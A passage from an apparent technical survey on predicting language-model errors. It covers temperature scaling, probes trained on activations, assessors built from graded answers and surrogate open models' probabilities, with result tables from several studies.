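For the two models, Sun and colleagues computed confidence by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token. Between 65% and 94% of the confidence scores were above 0.99. Rounded to four decimals, the scores still took 24 to 91 distinct values, many more than stated confidence did.

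The ranking improved only slightly, by 0.003 to 0.050 in the area under the precision-recall curve. This area measures how well the scores separate questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no", which is related to but not the same as separating right answers from wrong ones. The study therefore gives good evidence about how finely log-probabilities divide the cases, but weaker evidence about how well they predict errors. It also tested only two older models, too few to settle how log-probabilities compare with stated confidence, and stated confidence has improved on newer models.

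### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence by dividing the logits by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. It uses the same formula as the temperature setting for sampling, but the user applies it after the model has answered, so the answers stay the same. Log-probabilities work in place of logits because the two differ by a constant at each position, which cancels out.

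For a yes-or-no score such as P(True), the calculation is

p′ = σ(z / T), where z = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ is the logistic function defined earlier

With T = 3, probabilities of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.90 become 0.91, 0.82 and 0.68. The user chooses T using a set of graded answers, usually by minimising the average negative log-probability of the correct labels, and then checks calibration on other answers.

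No positive T can change the order of the three scores, because a higher z always gives a higher p′. The AUROC and the risk-coverage curve therefore stay the same. Tied scores stay tied, and a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still does. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) also uses Platt scaling, which passes the score through a fitted sigmoid function and likewise preserves the order.

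Temperature scaling brings a model's confidence scores closer to its actual accuracy. A user can then estimate the error rate above a threshold, or weigh the risk of a mistake against the effort of a review. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an assistant model on three tasks. In Hu's tests of content moderation, fitting one temperature per model reduced the calibration error of six open models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

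Mariya's results show that good calibration can coexist with a weak ranking:

| Model and language | AUROC | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.73 | 8.7 | 0.388 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.65 | 10.9 | 0.487 | 0.035 |
| Jais, English | 0.60 | 3.4 | 0.244 | 0.042 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.58 | 5.7 | 0.308 | 0.042 |

Qwen gave 69% of the English questions a confidence above 0.99, but only 66% of those answers were right. Scaling corrected most of this overconfidence. On Arabic questions, it lowered nearly all of Jais's scores to around 0.3, close to the model's overall accuracy. The result is much like the constant confidence of 0.70 in the ten-answer example.

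A single temperature also cannot correct errors that differ between groups of answers. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless content in Hu's tests as harmful. Its calibration error was 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones, so lowering its confidence everywhere would make it underconfident on the harmful items. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a DPO-trained Llama model from 0.195 to 0.113, while further training designed to improve calibration brought it to 0.024.

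Scaling can still affect which thresholds a user can reach if software rounds the scores or offers a fixed list of thresholds. Sun and colleagues spaced their thresholds about 0.005 apart. Before scaling, GPT-4o-mini could answer at most 5% of the questions while keeping errors to 5%, because many scores lay above the last useful threshold. After scaling, it could answer 63 to 75%. They chose the best threshold on the test data, so results would probably be somewhat worse in real use. Anyone who stores the log-probabilities at full precision and sets exact thresholds gets the same coverage without scaling.

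With more than two options, temperature scaling can change the order of questions ranked by confidence, although each question keeps its leading option. Suppose the leading logit on one question is 3.5 above each of three others. On a second question, it is 2 above the runner-up and 14 above the other two. The leading probabilities are 0.92 for the first question and 0.88 for the second at T = 1, but 0.52 and 0.65 at T = 3. Ranking by the log-probability margin between the top two options avoids this, because scaling divides every margin by the same number. The order can also change when the user scales each token's distribution before combining the tokens, as in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026).

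The fitted temperatures range from 1.9 to 10.9 across these studies, so a value from one model or task may not suit another. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) calibrates a post-trained model without graded answers, using a pretrained model as the guide. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, this lowered GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. Users would still need some graded answers to confirm that the correction works on their own questions.

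## Training a probe on a model's activations

Log-probabilities come only from a model's last layer. Someone who runs a downloaded model can also save the activations of every earlier layer and train a probe on them. Running the probe adds almost no compute, because the model produces the activations anyway. Training it requires graded answers. A probe can also score well just by detecting hard questions.

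### From graded answers to a fitted probe

The user first runs the model on a set of questions and grades the answers. The set needs plenty of both right and wrong answers, so Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, chose questions of middling difficulty for their models. They also avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess would be labelled "right". Responses that run out of tokens also produce bad labels. In one test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of answers to school maths problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 new tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token run would partly have learned to predict long responses.

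The model produces a separate vector for every token at every layer, so the user then chooses a token and a layer. The vector at the last token of the prompt allows a prediction before the model answers. Chat software adds a few marker tokens between the question and the reply. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried each of these tokens and kept the one that worked best on validation data. For predictions after the answer, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices. One is the vector at the last token, which can draw on all the text before it, and the other is the average of the vectors over the whole response.

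Like the classifier for follow-up questions, the usual probe is a logistic regression. Its inputs are the numbers in the saved vector h:

P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pᵢ is the probe's probability for that answer. The last term penalises large weights, which matters because h is long. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had 2,560 numbers for each programming task and trained on about 355 tasks at a time. With so many more weights than examples, a regression without a penalty could fit the training labels perfectly even if they were random.

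Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a simpler probe that has no weights to fit. It takes the average activations for right answers, μ_right, and for wrong answers, μ_wrong, and measures where a new vector lies along the line between them:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ_right − μ_wrong and μ is the midpoint of the two averages

Suppose activations had only two entries, averaging (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new vector of (4, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.7, which puts it on the same side of the midpoint as the average for right answers. The score is not a probability, so the user has to calibrate it on graded answers, for example with Platt scaling.

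This probe needs little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got fairly good results with 160 graded answers, and they did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of 48,540. They fitted the probe in under three minutes on an ordinary processor.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

Trying thirty layers and reporting the best test score will overstate how well the probe works, because one layer will probably do well partly by luck. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore reserved 10,000 trivia questions for choosing the layer. Probes on early layers predicted poorly, and the AUROC levelled off around the middle of the model. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end.

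Nested cross-validation sets aside less data, which helps when there are only a few hundred graded answers. Di Cicco split 444 tasks at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this 50 times. Within each training set, Di Cicco used five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty, then refitted the probe on the whole training set and tested it once on the remaining 20%. The mean AUROC was 0.881. The choice among the last eight of the model's 36 layers made little difference, since all eight scored between 0.873 and 0.878 in cross-validation.

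Any other quantity the pipeline estimates, such as the mean used to standardise the activations, has to come from the training data alone.

### Predicting from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on other subjects without retraining. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and read the activations before the models wrote anything. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. This text-based predictor is an assessor, which learns from the model's past results without using its activations. The table gives the AUROCs for two of the six models.

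| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, text | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same source as training) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Simple sums | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
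| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the text-based predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. On the next four kinds of question, the probe did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, so it had learned something that generalized better than a question's topic or wording. On GSM8K, neither method did much better than guessing for any model.

The probe transferred well to sums such as "5 plus 2" but failed on math word problems with several steps. The models solved only 11 to 44% of these word problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out much reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that reason before answering.

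The activations contain information about success in mathematics, but a probe has to be trained on mathematics problems to find it. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on such problems and compared them with TF-IDF, a word-count method that gives more weight to words that few other questions contain. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for question length alone. The margins were smaller in programming, where the probe scored 0.91 and TF-IDF 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, TF-IDF scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81.

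Predicting from the question whether the model would be right got harder as the model reasoned more. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. The 0.64 is uncertain because it averages three datasets, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model got 28 of those right at high effort. In a larger test on 2,975 competition problems, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate also fell as effort increased, from 0.58 to 0.40.

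TF-IDF's correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the drop is probably not specific to activations. At high effort, the outcome depends more on a long chain of reasoning that the model has not yet written. A probe with an extra layer of computation reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, but it did much worse than the simple probe on the competition problems.

### Reading the first token of the answer

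Liu and colleagues read the activations one token later, at the first token of the output. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on activations from six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and reported about 75% accuracy.

Across the six models, the classifier's accuracy averaged 74% on TriviaQA, compared with a baseline of 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. On MMLU the averages were 74% and 62%. For LLaMA 3 8B on TriviaQA, the gain was only 6 percentage points because the model answered 70% of the questions correctly, which made the baseline high. The AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.58 to 0.74 on MMLU.

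Features from the logit lens did better at ranking. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix W to the activations of earlier layers, which gives the token probabilities the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Liu and colleagues computed the entropy of these probabilities and the rank of the token the model eventually output at each layer. With these features, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.75 to 0.85. Classifiers that used only the earlier layers also beat those that used only the last one, which is evidence that white-box access provided information that the output probabilities did not.

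### Probes for semantic entropy

A probe can learn to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had the model answer each training question once at low temperature and saved the activations. They then sampled ten more answers to each question at temperature 1 and computed their count-based entropy. They divided the questions into high and low entropy, choosing the threshold that kept the values within each group as close as possible to the group's mean. With entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, for example, the threshold would fall between 0.3 and 1.2. They then trained a logistic regression to predict a question's group from the saved activations.

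Training takes ten extra answers per question but no reference answers, so any collection of suitable questions will do.

The entropy probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, and reading the last token of the question worked almost as well as reading the end of the answer. They detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. When Kossen and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the correctness probes, depending on the model. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

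Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. But an entropy probe, like repeated sampling, will probably miss errors that the model makes every time.

A probe can also score well just by recognising the form of a question. This is probably why the entropy probe for Llama 2 7B did unusually well on the biomedical set BioASQ, even in early layers. Many BioASQ questions ask for a yes or no, which leaves few possible meanings and so keeps the entropy low. Kossen and colleagues therefore ran a check on TriviaQA, adding a passage containing the answer to each prompt. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no such passages.

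### Comparing a probe with a reader of the text

A probe may pick up only information that is already in the text of the question and the response. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) found that a score from activations identified correct programs better than the model's own confidence, but left open whether the score reflected the logic of the code or surface patterns. To find out, the user has to train a second predictor on the text of the same questions and responses and compare the two.

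*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* has the most thorough comparison of this kind. It tests a looped model, which runs its layers several times for each token (here, 48 layers four times), on synthetic logic puzzles. Every predictor could use only the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the comparison included only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

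| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and depth of the proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

The probe scored 0.012 lower than DeBERTa, a small language model trained to classify text, with a 95% interval from 0.081 lower to 0.054 higher. This result removes the impression, created by comparing the probe only with the log-probabilities or the word counts, that it detects something the text does not show. Qwen's low score also shows that a poor result from one model reading the text is not enough to conclude that the text lacks the information.

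On the first set of puzzles, the tie between DeBERTa and the probe depended on how answers were labelled. The model sometimes gave more than one final answer, and the original labels used the last. When the labels used the first instead, DeBERTa's AUROC dropped to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, labelled by the first answer from the start, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe. So for this task, someone who can see the reasoning could probably train a text classifier instead of using the activations.

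In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt-based predictor, a difference smaller than the variation between test folds. On obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points worse. The prompt-based predictor used each question's category, and the model's accuracy ranged from 62% in the easiest category to 20% in the hardest.

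The probe trained by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, however, transferred to new subjects much better than their text-based predictor. This is evidence that a model's own activations contain information about its errors that the text-based predictor lacks. But that predictor used embeddings, and activations from another full language model would be a tougher comparison.

### Question length and difficulty

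Long questions are often harder, so a probe can predict errors by detecting length. Di Cicco tested this on programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then fitted a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 activation values and kept only the part the line did not explain:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + cⱼ · length)

A probe trained on these remainders scored 0.842, compared with 0.881 on the original activations, so most of the signal was not a linear effect of length. But the probe may still mostly detect difficulty. The benchmark labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well those labels alone predict success.

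The gain from activations can shrink considerably when the baseline includes measures of problem difficulty. On the second set of logic puzzles, activations raised the AUROC by 0.153 over log-probabilities alone. When the baseline also included six facts about each puzzle, such as proof depth and the number of rules, the gain was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

A cleaner test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write ten programs for each problem. They computed the AUROC first over all programs, and then only over pairs of programs for the same problem.

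| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder-30B, all programs | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same problem | gpt-oss-20b, all programs | gpt-oss-20b, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |

A probe that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish between two programs for the same problem, yet it reached an overall AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen3-Coder. Reading the finished code barely improved that figure. The overall AUROC could mislead someone into using the probe to choose the best of ten programs, where it would be little better than a random choice. It would be much more useful for deciding which problems to send to a stronger model or a person. For gpt-oss-20b, reading the code helped considerably with both tasks.

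On the second set of logic puzzles, the probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 same-question pairs, so it detected more than the question's difficulty. Word counts did about as well, at 75%. Both seem to have detected hasty answers. In the larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong response reached its answer first, and 52% otherwise. On GSM8K, the probe scored the right response higher in only 53% of same-question pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

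### Leakage and small test sets

Leakage occurs when information about the test labels reaches the probe during training or through its inputs. The most common cause is a random split that puts one answer to a question in the training set and another in the test set. The probe can then score well by memorizing the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that this inflated results in earlier work on the same model. Keeping all answers to a question in the same set prevents this kind of leakage.

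Cutting the text in the wrong place also leaks information about the answer. An earlier version of the looped-model study claimed to predict correctness before the answer, using all the text up to the "final answer" line. A later audit found that 56% of the responses had stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe was partly evaluating an answer already in the text. On GSM8K, the cut came where the correct number first appeared, so the length of the text depended on whether the model had found the answer. The newer test cut every response at 48 tokens, so the cut didn't depend on labels.

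Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a probe adds anything. With 170 logic puzzles and about 19 wrong answers in the test set, activations improved the AUROC by 0.141, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. With 680 puzzles, the gain was 0.111 and the interval ran from 0.056 to 0.169. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicted whether shortcuts would mislead a model on physics questions beat an entropy-based predictor by 0.033. With 135 groups of test questions, the interval ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe could be clearly better or worse. When a question has several answers, these intervals should come from resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

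### New subjects, languages and benchmarks

Probes usually lose accuracy on material unlike their training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on narrow topics, such as Olympic medals, often did worse on other topics than the probe trained on varied trivia. The narrow probes' weight vectors were mostly at right angles, which suggests that each probe had learned cues specific to its dataset.

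Probes also do worse when only the programming language changes. Campos and colleagues asked each model whether a program was correct, and trained a probe on the activations at the point where the model would reply. When they trained on one language and tested on another, with different problems, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b. Using the probability the model gave to "yes" instead required no training, and its AUROC hardly changed, at about 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss-20b probe was therefore no better than this log-probability in a new language.

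A related task is to predict whether the model's own verdict on a program is right. A probe for Qwen3-Coder scored 0.70 on the programming puzzles of LiveCodeBench but 0.48, no better than chance, on the more practical tasks of BigCodeBench.

As a remedy, Campos and colleagues also tried copying parts of the activations from one program's run into another's, searching for the part that changed the model's verdict from yes to no. This reduced each activation vector to six numbers, on which they trained a new probe. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new programming language, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, while six numbers chosen at random gave 0.48 to 0.61. The method did not help with gpt-oss-20b, and finding the six numbers took several hours of GPU time per layer.

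### When the model believes its wrong answer

Even a probe that transfers well may be detecting whether the model believes its answer is right, not whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so ordinary tests cannot show which one the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where they conflict. Lu sampled right and wrong answers to the same questions from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then asked each model whether it believed each answer was correct.

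A probe that detects correctness should score right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. Lu trained difference-of-means probes on mathematics, using only correctness labels, and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probes scored the wrong but endorsed answer higher in most comparisons (57 to 87%).

Lu kept only questions on which the model had given both right and wrong answers and had judged them with confidence, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. The results do fit those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Their probe gave its lowest scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know", and some wrong answers with very high scores were near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne's birth year.

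This kind of probe will tend to miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently and with high stated confidence, which repeated sampling and stated confidence also miss. Before relying on a probe, the user can ask the model whether each answer in the test set is correct, then compute the probe's AUROC on only the answers the model labels correct. If that AUROC is close to 0.5, the probe adds little to asking the model.

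## Using past results and other models in place of missing access

Users of a closed model can't train a probe on it because they don't receive its activations. But they can grade its answers and train a predictor on the results. They can also run the same questions through an open model and read its probabilities. Both substitutes rely on different models tending to get the same questions wrong.

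### Building an assessor

An assessor predicts from the question alone whether a particular model will answer correctly. Building one takes five steps:

1. Collect questions like those the model will face in use.
2. Run the model on them with the settings people will use, and grade the answers.
3. Turn each question into numbers, for example with a text embedding.
4. Train a classifier on most of the graded questions to predict right or wrong.
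5. Calibrate the classifier, then test it on questions that played no part in training or calibration.

After training, the assessor needs nothing more from the closed model.

Published predictors of this kind use many graded answers. Xiao and colleagues trained on about 10,000 per model. A smaller project can train on fewer, but it also needs enough test questions to measure how well its assessor predicts errors. If the assessor's true AUROC is 0.75 and the model gets 20% of questions wrong, the 95% margin of error, by the usual approximation, is about ±0.075 with 200 test questions and ±0.024 with 2,000. A few hundred graded answers can therefore show whether an assessor does better than chance, but comparing two assessors takes a few thousand.

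### Assessors on one benchmark and on many

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested simple assessors on 41 models, 38 open ones and three versions of GPT-4o. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning text into numbers (embeddings) with one of three classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. Most pairs had an AUROC close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7. No type of embedding was consistently best.

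A model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless, so the benchmark also measures what share of questions the assessor can accept while keeping errors below a limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor did well, partly because the most accurate model was already right 75% of the time. The share of accepted questions dropped sharply at a limit of 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. Results were also lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on. People may not do much better than assessors. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which people only marginally beat random guessing at predicting GPT-4's success.

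Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the embeddings with ratings of what each question demands. GPT-4o rated every question on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or above", including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers trained a separate random forest on these 19 ratings for each of 15 models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

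The ratings can also help explain a failure. In the journal version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it would get about half the questions right. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands only level 2, and the model solved 90.5% of that set. On OlymMATH Hard, where some demands reach 4 or 5, it solved 13.3%.

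The table compares the demand-based assessor with two others. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

| What the assessor reads | AUROC, same tasks | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, same tasks | ECE, new tasks | Training time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 4 seconds |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 160 seconds |
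| Question text (fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 300 GPU-hours |

When the test questions came from new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's AUROC was 0.75 and the other two did much worse. Its AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the rest. The four-second training time excludes most of the work. GPT-4o first had to produce about 290,000 ratings, and it has to rate each new question before the assessor can make a prediction. Using only six of the scales gave comparable results and would cut that work considerably.

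These AUROCs are much higher than those in *PredictaBoard*, partly because of better features but probably more because of the mix of questions. Even the word embeddings scored 0.805 here, while similar methods mostly failed on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 98.9% on date arithmetic to 27.2% on a set of chemistry tasks, so an assessor can do well by recognising the kind of task.

For example, suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 30 of 100 on another. An assessor that can only tell the benchmarks apart gives every question in the easy set the same high score and every question in the hard set the same low score. Its AUROC across all 200 questions is 0.85, although it can't rank any two questions from the same benchmark. An assessor is therefore more useful to a company whose customers ask about many subjects, from dates to chemistry, than to a clinic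 that asks only one kind of question. The clinic should compute the AUROC on its own questions and expect it to be below 0.84.

### Learning from several models' results

If models tend to fail on the same questions, one model's graded answers should help predict another's errors. Xiao and colleagues tested this with predictors that read both the question and the response. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the combined results of eight models. Each training example contained a question, a response and the name of the model that wrote it, followed by "yes" or "no" for whether the response was right. The predictor's confidence is its P(True).

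This combined predictor beat predictors trained on a single model's results. On MMLU, its AUROC was 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B's, compared with 0.857 and 0.811 for the single-model predictors. It also worked on two models whose results were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 for Phi-3-mini and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for predictors trained on those models' own answers.

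A user could therefore train a predictor on open models and apply it to a closed model from the first day, but would still need some graded answers from the closed model to check the predictor's calibration. The held-out models were also open and answered questions from the same benchmark, so the predictor could do worse on a much stronger closed model.

The predictor relied little on which model had answered. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of the signal must have come from how hard the question was and whether the option was plausible.

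Users who can't fine-tune a model can put graded examples in the prompt instead. For each new answer, Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five most similar graded examples and showed them to Qwen3-32B before asking for its confidence. For Gemma 3 27B's answers on MMLU, this raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796 and lowered the calibration error from 0.166 to 0.119. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit. Prompting took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 seconds for the fine-tuned predictor.

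### Reading an open model's probabilities

A surrogate model needs graded answers only for calibration. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) took answers from GPT-4, which did not return probabilities at the time, and confidence scores from Llama 2 70B. Both models answered the same multiple-choice question. The probability Llama 2 gave its own answer became the confidence score for GPT-4's answer, even if the two answers differed.

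The table gives average AUROCs over 12 datasets. The mixed score is a weighted average of the model's stated confidence and the surrogate's probability.

| Model that answered | Its stated confidence | Llama 2 70B's probability | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The surrogate helped GPT-3.5 most, since that model's stated confidence was almost useless. For GPT-4, the surrogate was barely better than stated confidence. The paper's headline figures look stronger because its "AUC" is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage, not the AUROC. A random score on that measure gets the model's accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. The surrogate raised GPT-4's figure from 80.5% to 82.1%.

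Mixing worked because GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers, and the surrogate's probabilities could rank those answers. Giving the surrogate a weight of 0.1%, only enough to break ties, raised the AUROC to 0.692 and achieved most of the gain from the best weight, which was 40%. Stated confidence has improved since 2023, but recent models still tend to state the same few values, so tie-breaking may remain useful.

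Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the result to the same questions being hard for different models. GPT-4's correctness was more strongly correlated with that of Llama 2 70B (0.39) than with that of the smaller Llama 2 13B (0.19), and the 70B model was the better surrogate. A surrogate does not have to answer a hard question correctly, as long as its probabilities are more spread out on hard questions than on easy ones.

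This score doesn't depend on what the closed model wrote. In the Canberra example, a surrogate might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.84 and "Sydney" 0.11. If the closed model answers "Sydney", the score is still 0.84. The alternative is to use the surrogate's probability for the closed model's answer, which is 0.11 here and correctly suggests an error. But it also gives low scores to correct answers on questions the surrogate would get wrong, so it should suit a surrogate about as capable as the closed model.

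*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tested the second version on agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. The surrogate, Qwen-3.8 27B, read the text leading up to each action and gave a probability for each of the action's tokens. The product of these probabilities was nearly useless, because harder tasks led to longer actions and almost every score was close to zero. Length-normalised scores did better on some benchmarks than on others, but all the surrogate scores were poor at separating successes from failures. One likely reason is that many closed models hide their reasoning, so the surrogate had to judge their actions without it.

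*Proxy Confidence* (2026) also proposes checking agents' actions with a second model's log-probabilities, without any training. It argues that stated confidence is least reliable when a model is confidently wrong, and that a second model's probabilities are available no matter what the closed model's provider withholds. The second point is sound, but the poor results in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* are a reason to test the second model on graded tasks before relying on it.

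Two models can also choose the same answer with different confidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when measurements on open models support claims about closed ones. They found that the match between models' probabilities in classification tasks partly reflects agreement on the answers rather than similar fine-grained confidence. If one model gives a label a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60, they agree on the label, but only the second probability indicates the uncertainty that an error predictor needs.

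*Trust in One Round* (2026) uses a substitute for a closed model's activations rather than its probabilities. It feeds the question and the closed model's answer to BERT, a small older language model, and trains a confidence model on BERT's activations. These activations depend only on the text, so they can't contain any information about the closed model beyond what its answer shows. The method is therefore better understood as a text classifier, and it is fairer to compare it with other text classifiers.

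### Whether a model has private information about its errors

A model's activations might contain information about its errors that no other model could supply, and all these substitutes would miss it. Xiao and colleagues tested for such information by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Predictor | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, with response | Llama's results, with response |
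|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted Llama's MMLU results from the question alone about as well as Llama did, with AUROCs of 0.753 and 0.747. The paper highlights the accuracies, 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama, but these are weak evidence. Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting "right" would have scored about the same.

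When Llama's response was included, Qwen predicted Llama's results much better than Llama did. Qwen answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen could recognise some wrong answers that Llama failed to detect, and this knowledge of the subject mattered more than being the model under test.

The results don't rule out a little private information. On questions alone, Qwen's lead over Llama was 0.031 when predicting Qwen's results and 0.006 when predicting Llama's. If Qwen were only a better predictor in general, the two leads should be similar. The difference is small and may be partly noise.

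In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared probes on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict its results. One probe used the model's own activations at the end of the question, and the others used activations from different models given the same question.

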